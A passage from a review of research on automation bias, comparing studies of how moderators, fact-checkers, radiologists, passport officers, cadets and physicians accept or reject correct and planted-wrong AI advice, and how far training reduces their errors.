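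By the time of the appeals, Google had the missing context from Mark's explanation and, later, the result of the police investigation. A working appeals process would have given someone the authority to weigh both. Google may have thought the video justified its decision, but the police had access to the same account and cleared Mark. Refusing to reconsider therefore seems a bigger failure than the first review. Because missing real abuse is so serious, a company can reasonably tell its first reviewers to report doubtful pictures, as long as it is willing to correct the resulting mistakes.

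### Fact-checkers who trusted the AI too much

Fact-checking is similar to moderation, but researchers can usually establish the right answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Specially trained raters had provided the correct answers. A separate AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual workers without help. But on the 280 sentences the AI was unsure about, a majority vote of the workers was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

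The researchers then gave different groups of workers different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The table shows their accuracy on the sentences the AI was unsure about.

| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

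The 45% is an estimate from that group's overall accuracy. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped workers when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, so overall they did not do significantly better than workers without help. Seeing only the evidence gave workers something to check without telling them what to conclude. It improved their accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably reduce it when the AI was wrong.

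Everyone who saw the AI's output was warned, in the tutorial and on the screen, that it could be misleading. The warnings didn't prevent over-reliance. They may have reduced it, but no group saw the output without a warning, so we can't tell from this study by how much. A bonus didn't prevent over-reliance either. Some workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on the cases it got wrong than those who worked alone.

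Practice looks more promising. In a later round, unaided workers from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, or about 30% fewer errors. Some had done the task before, or similar tasks for other teams. Practice may explain the improvement, but weaker workers may also just have been less likely to come back. AI help that suits beginners can apparently hinder more skilled workers. In the later round, evidence no longer raised accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output, including the AI's stated confidence, reduced it from 74.1% to 70.0%.

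### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found what looks like the opposite problem. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and learned the right answer after each judgement. The estimates were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements the AI rated 80% likely to be true were true.

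Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI 73.3%. Participants did better than the AI when it was unsure. When it put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while following it would have been no better than chance. But when the AI was confident that a statement was true or false, they would have done better to follow it.

The main reason was participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's tendency to discount the AI would add only 0.1. Someone who weighed their own judgement and the AI's perfectly would gain 2.2 points. Since participants got about 27% of statements wrong, a course that taught only perfect weighing would prevent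 about 8% of their mistakes.

That doesn't limit what training can do, because a course might also teach people to search better. Agarwal and colleagues did not test training but mention it as a subject for future work. They also note that radiologists in an earlier study showed the reverse pattern, judging their own ability well but giving the AI too little weight. A course designed for one group could therefore miss the other group's problem.

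People also made less effort when the AI's rating was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50–50. Surprisingly, the quality of their own judgement fell noticeably only for statements that the AI confidently rated false.

The two experiments can be reconciled because their participants faced different situations. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the most striking errors came when workers followed the AI after reading a persuasive argument, on sentences where it had low confidence and was often wrong. Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw only a number, and their most damaging mistake was ignoring it when the AI had high confidence. Telling everyone to be more sceptical would probably help the first group and harm the second. A useful course would have to teach people when to trust the AI, which is harder than teaching general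 scepticism.

Neither experiment reproduces a moderator's job. The participants did not spend their days looking at violent material, and Jain and colleagues told theirs to put quality before quantity. Participants could also look up the answer, whereas a moderator cannot search the web to find out whether an insult between two strangers was a joke.

### What platforms would need to release

Platforms could measure the effect of training on their own moderators without much disruption. They rarely need to give everyone a new course on the same day, so they could choose at random who takes it first. They could then place posts with known AI errors, along with correct flags, in the ordinary queues of both groups and count how often moderators miss the errors or override the correct flags. The trial would be small for a platform with thousands of moderators. Detecting a fall in the miss rate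 from 40% to 30% would require about 350 known errors in each group, and somewhat more because decisions by the same moderator tend to be similar.

Outside researchers would need a record of each sampled decision showing what the software recommended, whether the moderator saw the recommendation, what the moderator decided and how long the decision took. They would also need the post's language, what training the moderator had received and when, and a second judgement from someone with more context who did not know the first decision. Platforms could replace names with codes and withhold the posts.

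The DSA's current figures do not include this, and researchers have had trouble getting data that is far less sensitive. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data, such as the number of likes and comments on a post.

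## Whether experienced or AI-literate reviewers make fewer errors

Platforms release little about their moderators' training, so much of the evidence on skill and oversight comes from comparing groups that already differ in professional skill or knowledge of AI. Because people weren't randomly assigned to these groups, differences in their error rates may also reflect selection, motivation or age.

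### Years of practice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from mistaken advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and gave each a category on the standard BI-RADS scale. For each image, the researchers chose a category to suggest, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

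| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, though they still got over half the images wrong. They also departed from correct suggestions slightly less often than the inexperienced ones did (18% against 20%), so their advantage didn't come simply from being more suspicious of the AI.

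If experience explained the whole gap, extensive experience would have prevented 32% of the beginners' wrong ratings, and moderate experience only 6%. The 32% estimate is imprecise because the very experienced group had only five people. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, and no training course resembles that much practice.

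*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, partly because the AI was simulated. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment also had no unaided readings for comparison. Some of the wrong ratings may therefore have come from difficult images rather than bad advice.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly flagged a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's finding. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

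Without AI, the three groups were about equally good at dismissing the harmless features. The experts' advantage apparently came from keeping to their own reading when the AI disagreed. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, but the groups ranked in the same order as in the mammography experiment.

Years in a job don't always bring this advantage. Australia's passport office uses face recognition software to catch people who apply under a second name. The software finds the existing passport photos most like the applicant's, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the same person. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested this decision with real passport photos. Participants had 18 seconds to compare an applicant with eight candidates, and the applicant was among them half the time.

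The 24 ordinary passport officers had worked there for an average of eight years, and officers in this role checked about 60 such lists a day. These 24 officers got 48.1% of the lists right, and untrained students and members of the public got 47.6%. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their time comparing faces in detail, got 69.1% right. Length of service made no difference within either group of staff, although individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

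Like the experienced radiologists, the examiners were better at telling matches from non-matches, not just readier to say "no match". They chose the wrong face less often, but when the applicant's photo was on the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say it was absent. This suggests they would let through about as many people with a second identity as the ordinary officers would, but send investigators after the wrong person less often.

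An earlier experiment found much the same about ordinary officers. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked officers to compare photos with people standing in front of them, and the officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. They did no better than the general population on a standard face-matching test. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their experience or training. Officers presumably seldom find out when they have overlooked a match, which may be why they improve so little with so much practice.

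### A little knowledge of AI

Knowing how AI works is different from being able to read a scan or match a face. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how this knowledge affects reliance on AI. Its participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, had to identify aircraft, a very simple version of the problem that Patriot crews faced in 2003.

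Participants learned to tell their own country's planes from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the wings. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the plane. After their first answer, they usually received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or switch.

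Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's background in AI by combining a two-question quiz, familiarity (such as having read about AI in the news) and experience (such as programming or using AI applications). The table shows how often their statistical model predicts people would switch after AI advice.

| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
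| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve by what people know at each stage. Those who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it. Those who know a little rely on it most, because they have heard what it can do and think they understand it, but have not learned where it fails. People with a strong background know both what it can do and where it fails. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. If the explanation is right, a short course that mainly shows what AI can do could move a wary beginner to the point on the curve where people over-rely on AI most.

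People also switch when they take good advice, so the rise doesn't prove that a little knowledge causes more errors. How accurately people used the advice is more informative about judgement. Among those who had done badly in the practice rounds, this accuracy rose from about 50% for people with the least AI background to nearly 70% for people with the most.

The fall at the top of the curve is also less certain than it looks. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants gave fully correct answers to both quiz questions. Judging by the published coefficients, the combined figure of 16% appears to be a prediction for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86. The same formula gives about 19% at 0.86, so the best-informed people probably relied on the AI about as much as the least informed.

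Reviewers also need some sense of when they are likely to be wrong, or they will not check again. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more (a correlation of 0.21) and did no better on the problems.

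In a second study of 245 ChatGPT users, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.20. Among participants who claimed more technical understanding, confidence was also a worse guide to whether their answers were right. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested in comments published by Aalto University that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI.

That may be so, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Literacy was also self-reported, and someone who overrates their test score may overrate their knowledge of AI for the same reason. The result is weak evidence that learning about AI makes people overconfident. It is better evidence that employers can't find good reviewers by asking them how well they understand AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) supports this, since students' ratings of their own AI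 skills did not predict how they used a chatbot or how well they did on a science task.

### Cadets and civilians

West Point cadets did better than civilians at the aircraft task. Kahn and colleagues gave it to 236 cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture.

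Cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals appear to include rounds in which the AI's advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, which gave rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

It is harder to tell whether cadets made better use of good advice. According to the paper, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, but the counts suggest that these figures include rounds where the advice matched the person's first answer, so there was nothing to reject. If the AI was right in half the rounds, as the design implies, cadets made about 30 helpful switches (6% of rounds) and civilians about 80 (5%). On these rough figures, the AI's advice slightly increased the number of correct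 answers among cadets and reduced it among civilians.

Cadets also considered how well tested the source of the advice was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still undergoing testing. Civilians switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases, respectively. The cadets' pattern is close to what a good training course would aim for, and general suspicion would not produce it.

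Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's instruction helped the cadets, though they can't prove it. The cadets' AI background, as measured by a quiz and questionnaire, probably wasn't what protected them. They did do better on the quiz, with 14% answering both questions correctly, compared with 0.3% in the original survey. But a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice once the model controlled for their group. The cadets' average background score, 0.41, is also close to the point where the earlier study's fitted curve peaks (about 0.42), although the two papers weight the score slightly differently.

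Skill at the task itself is a more likely explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52%, little better than guessing between two answers. Someone guessing has no good reason to stick to their first answer when an AI disagrees. The gap in harmful switches remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have been incomplete.

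The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task depends on recognising planes and the average person still knows little about AI. That is reasonable for the task but less convincing for attitudes to AI. Three years of using chatbots could have taught young people that a fluent machine is sometimes wrong, even if they had not trained at West Point.

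### Selection, motivation and age

Selection could explain part of every advantage in these comparisons. West Point chooses its students, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. Radiologists who are bad at the job may leave before they have 15 years' experience. White and colleagues report that the passport office had no formal selection test for examiners, but that people who believed they were good at matching faces may have been more likely to stay. Since examiners' ability varied widely and was unrelated to length of service, selection could account for much of their advantage. The examiners also worked alongside other specialists and received feedback, so training is also a plausible explanation.

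Motivation is harder to rule out as an explanation for the cadets than for the others. Cadets expect to use such systems in combat, where a mistake could kill someone, whereas a member of the public may just want to finish the survey. The bonus course points are an unlikely cause, because cadets received them for completing the survey, whether or not their answers were right.

Small payments don't seem to make people much better at judging their own work. In their second study, Fernandes and colleagues offered participants a 50 pence bonus for accurately estimating their scores. ChatGPT users still overestimated theirs by nearly four points, about as much as people working without AI. Such a small bonus is a poor test of whether people would judge their work better when a career or a patient's life was at stake.

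Age is unlikely to explain the cadets' results, because both groups averaged about 22. Among radiologists, age and experience rise together, so the mammography experiment can't separate their effects. At the passport office, age may have hidden a benefit of training, since the ordinary officers averaged 46 and the untrained group 27. If face matching gets harder with age, training could have offset the officers' decline. But the examiners averaged 41 and still easily beat the untrained group.

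For each comparison, the table shows the share of errors that training would have prevented if it explained the whole gap between the groups. The count includes only errors made after wrong AI advice for the cadets and radiologists, but all errors on the software's lists for passport staff.

| Comparison | Error rate, less skilled group | Error rate, more skilled group | Share prevented if training explained it all |
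|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians and cadets | 18.2% | 8.3% | 54% |
| Ordinary passport officers and specialist examiners | 51.9% | 30.9% | 40% |
| Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists | 80.2% | 54.5% | 32% |
| Untrained people and ordinary passport officers | 52.4% | 51.9% | 1% |

The first three shares probably overstate what a training course would achieve, because selection favoured the more skilled group and motivation may have too. They are still large enough that training could matter a good deal. The groups that did better had specialised in the task or, in the cadets' case, were better at it from the start. Years in a job and feeling knowledgeable about AI were much less reliable signs of a good reviewer.

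Every group made errors, including the most skilled. Most of the evidence concerns commission errors. The aircraft task could not detect omission errors because participants always answered before the AI gave advice. Omission errors can be just as serious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancer.

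## Trials that give physicians wrong AI advice

Experienced radiologists and specialist face examiners miss fewer errors than other people, but their skills were not randomly assigned. Medical researchers can at least control the advice. They can plant errors in an AI system's suggestions and compare physicians' answers with and without those errors to measure how much bad advice misleads them. They can run the same test on physicians who have taken an AI course.

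### A biased model in American hospitals

A team led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan published an early trial of this kind in JAMA in 2023. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 457 clinicians read written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting lung condition) was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

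Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data*. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from the unaided baseline, according to *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026).

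Some clinicians also saw which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used, which could reveal that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features. Seeing these areas recovered little of the lost accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says this is because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A course might teach that, but the trial didn't test one.

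Clinicians got about 27% of answers wrong on their own and about 38% wrong with the biased model. If the cases were equally hard, over-reliance on the model's bad advice accounts for 11 of every 38 wrong answers, or about 30%. A course that only taught clinicians to ignore bad advice could have prevented those errors. Clinicians would have made the other 70% anyway, and preventing them would have required better diagnosis.

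### Forty-four physicians with a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a trial that Ihsan Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, and colleagues ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had already completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

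Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far more than a content moderator or a doctor dismissing a drug alert has.

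Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI instead suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), citing a muscle test that did not appear in the case. A physician could therefore catch the error by comparing the advice with the patient's details.

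According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians named three possible diagnoses for each case and listed the findings for and against them. They then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the full answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
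|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

NEJM AI published the trial in April 2026. Bihorac cites that version and gives the same two reasoning scores as the preprint. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes 76% and 90% from the published version, which match the preprint's figures for the top diagnosis. The unadjusted gap between the reasoning scores is 11.6 points, and the 14-point figure comes from a statistical adjustment.

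Both averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which everyone had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the second group scored about 62% on the cases with errors, 23 points below the first group. That gap would be smaller if some physicians noticed an error and then distrusted sound advice, because part of the drop would then have come from the other three cases. The effect was probably larger among physicians who read the bad advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

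According to the trial's registration, both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. The abstract of a talk in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) instead describes the gap as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians".

The loss of good advice could explain a large part of the lower scores among physicians given wrong advice. In another trial by the same team, which LUMS describes, physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. If sound advice helps that much, a physician who rejected every planted error could still score well below a colleague who received sound advice.

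A group without AI would separate the two effects. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a small 2021 Japanese trial that included one. Eleven physicians read 16 cases with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and the other eleven read them without it. The list omitted the correct diagnosis in half the cases, so the difference between the groups on those eight cases measures only the harm from incorrect lists.

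### What an untrained group would add

The Lahore trial found that physicians were still vulnerable to automation bias after 20 hours of AI literacy training. Ashoo takes the trial as evidence that the training made no difference, but it can't show this because, as Bihorac points out, everyone took the course. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, about the same or better.

The result does put a rough ceiling on the preventable share. If trained physicians got the top diagnosis wrong in about 38% of the cases with errors, m1 is about 38%, and the course prevented at most 62% of failures. The actual share depends on how often untrained physicians would have failed on the same cases:

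| Failure rate without the course | Failure rate with the course | Preventable share |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 38% | 0% |
| 50% | 38% | 24% |
| 76% | 38% | 50% |

Even the last row is plausible. Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They found only 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. However, spotting false statements is a different task from making a diagnosis, so their 84% miss rate can't replace data from the missing group.

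Jabbour's clinicians are not a good substitute either. Their accuracy was about 14 points lower with the biased model than with the standard one, whereas the trained physicians in Lahore lost about 23 points on the cases with errors. The two trials used different diseases, scoring methods and kinds of advice, so the larger drop in Lahore does not show that training made physicians more vulnerable. ChatGPT gave an argument in fluent prose, while Jabbour's model gave predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes over-reliance more likely, but notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

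A better trial would have four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice. Comparing the two groups that received sound advice would show whether the course had merely made physicians suspicious, and whether it had taught them to get more out of ChatGPT, which could raise their scores without improving their ability to catch errors.

Such a trial would have to be much larger. The Lahore team planned for 25 physicians per group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points between two groups. Detecting a change of 8 points in the harm done by flawed advice would take about 50 physicians in each of four groups, or 200 in all. That is feasible, and researchers could offer the untrained physicians the course afterwards.

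*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the team's next trial, in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in its advice on three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. Some of the mistakes that trained physicians make are therefore avoidable, but this trial, like the previous one, doesn't show whether more training would prevent them.

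### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning, so the drop in scores in Lahore may not be due to automation bias. A senior colleague who confidently suggested ALS and mentioned a muscle test might have misled just as many physicians. The trial cannot rule this out, because all the wrong advice came from ChatGPT. Under the trial's registration, a larger gap in scores counts as a sign of stronger automation bias.

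The preprint emphasises that the physicians deferred to ChatGPT voluntarily, since nobody had to consult it. This makes the result more worrying for hospitals, but it doesn't answer the objection, because people also consult colleagues voluntarily and sometimes defer to ones who are wrong.

Researchers could settle the matter by giving physicians identical wrong advice and randomly attributing it to ChatGPT, a senior colleague or a reference book. Horowitz and Kahn varied the stated source this way in their aircraft experiment, though with members of the public. Physicians would also need the same information about how often each source had been right, because trusting a reliable specialist more than a chatbot is sensible. If the advice did more damage when attributed to ChatGPT, the extra damage would be specific to machines, whereas equal damage from all three sources would mean the problem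 was a general weakness in handling second opinions.

There is reason to teach physicians about AI if they struggle specifically with wrong advice from machines. If they struggle with wrong advice from any source, they have more reason to learn diagnostic reasoning, including the habit of checking every opinion against the patient's own findings. That habit would have exposed the problem with the muscle test in the ALS case, and physicians can learn it without knowing how a language model works.

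Jabbour's trial offers a little evidence on this point. Accuracy fell even among clinicians who saw the biased predictions without explanations, and so had no misleading argument to follow. Apparently a machine's prediction can influence clinicians without any explanation. But a colleague's unexplained opinion might influence them just as much, so the trial doesn't settle the objection.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

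Physicians also need to notice when a system that used to work well no longer does. Schlicker and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, which Neely (2026) summarises in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%.

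The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said so.

In the final stage, the AI was wrong every time, so anyone who always followed it would have scored zero. The physicians still got more than half the answers right, which means that many rejected individual answers without concluding that the system had failed. In the first stage, the AI was right 90% of the time but the physicians scored only 81%, so they must have rejected some correct answers.

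Smaller declines are hard for any individual to detect. Over 20 recordings, an AI that is right 60% of the time makes about eight errors, and one that is right 50% of the time makes about ten. With so few cases, no amount of training would let a physician reliably tell the two apart. Neely reports that the researchers recommend monitoring by organisations, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions. The fall to 0% should have been much easier to notice, and training might have helped more with that.

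The researchers also asked one group to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve performance. In the final stage, that group got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. This is surprising because Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. With only 48 physicians, chance could account for some of the gap.

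The experiment supports Jabbour's finding that physicians often fail to correct a faulty system, but it probably exaggerates how often this would happen in a clinic. It tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do. In the final stage, the researchers mismatched what physicians heard with what they saw, so some wrong answers may have come from this confusing evidence rather than from trust in the AI.

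### Where dermatologists went wrong

The mistakes are easier to classify when researchers know each physician's answer before they see the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded this for 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After each one, they saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. They rated whether the sources supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

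The researchers did not plant CORA's errors. Overall, CORA raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows where the remaining mistakes arose.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 44 |

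CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician's final answer was also wrong in 61 of them. The physician had started with the right answer and given it up in only 17 of those 61. Teaching physicians to stand by their own correct judgement could therefore have prevented at most 28% of the 61 errors, which is close to the 30% estimated from Jabbour's figures. In the other 44, the physician was already wrong before CORA answered. To avoid those errors, the physician would have needed to know more dermatology or have a reason to reconsider.

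Physicians more often made the opposite mistake. In 61 other decisions, they started with a wrong answer, saw CORA's correct one and still ended up wrong. A course that discouraged reliance on AI could therefore easily do more harm than good, at least with an assistant that is right seven times out of eight.

Physicians who had the right answer were good at rejecting wrong advice that seemed unsupported. When they thought none of CORA's sources backed its wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. This fits the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu fairly well, because whether physicians overruled CORA depended on how convincing its evidence looked. But the researchers did not assign the supporting citations at random, so physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for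 CORA's.

Training physicians to read the cited sources more critically would probably prevent some of these reversals, but an answer can be wrong even when a source seems to support it. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. If a physician learned to trust supported answers, about one in fourteen of the answers they accepted would still be wrong.

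## Experiments with warnings, instructions and AI literacy courses

The Lahore trial couldn't measure the effect of its AI course because every physician had taken it. Other researchers have varied the instruction, usually at random, so their results measure the preventable share directly. Most of their participants were students or online volunteers rather than working reviewers, and the instruction ranged from a single sentence to a two-hour workshop.

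### A lesson about automation bias

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran early experiments of this kind in a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a version in which students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. A decision aid announced events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told students that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map were always right, so anyone who checked them could catch every error.

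One experiment measured how many errors the aid caused. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Overall, though, they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

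In the training experiment, researchers gave all 144 students the same demonstration and five minutes of practice, but varied what they told them about checking the aid.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Preventable share |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 | – |
| You must check it | 3.31 | 14% |
| You must check it, because people over-rely on such aids and make two kinds of error | 2.59 | 33% |

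The 14% difference linked to the order to check was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Students who also heard an explanation of automation bias made 22% fewer commission errors than students who had only been ordered to check, so the explanation seems to have helped.

None of the instructions had a detectable effect on omission errors, although the lesson on bias also covered these errors and told students to watch the instruments even when the aid gave no alert. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. If that figure applied to every group, the lesson prevented 1.25 of 5.69 errors of both kinds combined, or 22%.

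A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong directive gives people a cue to check. When the aid fails silently, they have no cue, so they have to keep scanning the instruments while also following the target. Training can teach people to do this but can't give them more attention. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that both kinds of error come from how people divide their attention.

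Skitka doesn't report how often each group ignored correct directives, so some of the improvement could have come from a general reluctance to obey the aid. Even the best-instructed students followed 43% of the wrong directives, although they had perfectly accurate instruments to check.

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second person would reduce errors. Half of the crews in the training experiment had a co-pilot, who shared responsibility for monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve. Crews of two made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, perhaps because the co-pilots were too busy or because each person relied on the other. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen made no difference either. A parallel study found that automation bias persisted in crews of professional pilots, but it had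 no solo pilots for comparison.

### One sentence about AI error

Vicente and Matute (2026) tested much shorter instruction in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants imagined they were clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease. They classified each tissue image as positive or negative according to whether it had more dark or light cells. For the first 60 images, an AI system displayed its answer above the picture. It was wrong on ten of them, all with one particular mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

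In the first experiment, 175 university students all read that the system offered recommendations to help doctors. One group also read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, and another that 80% were correct. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 online volunteers, used a more general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. Their control groups read only that such systems can help reduce human error.

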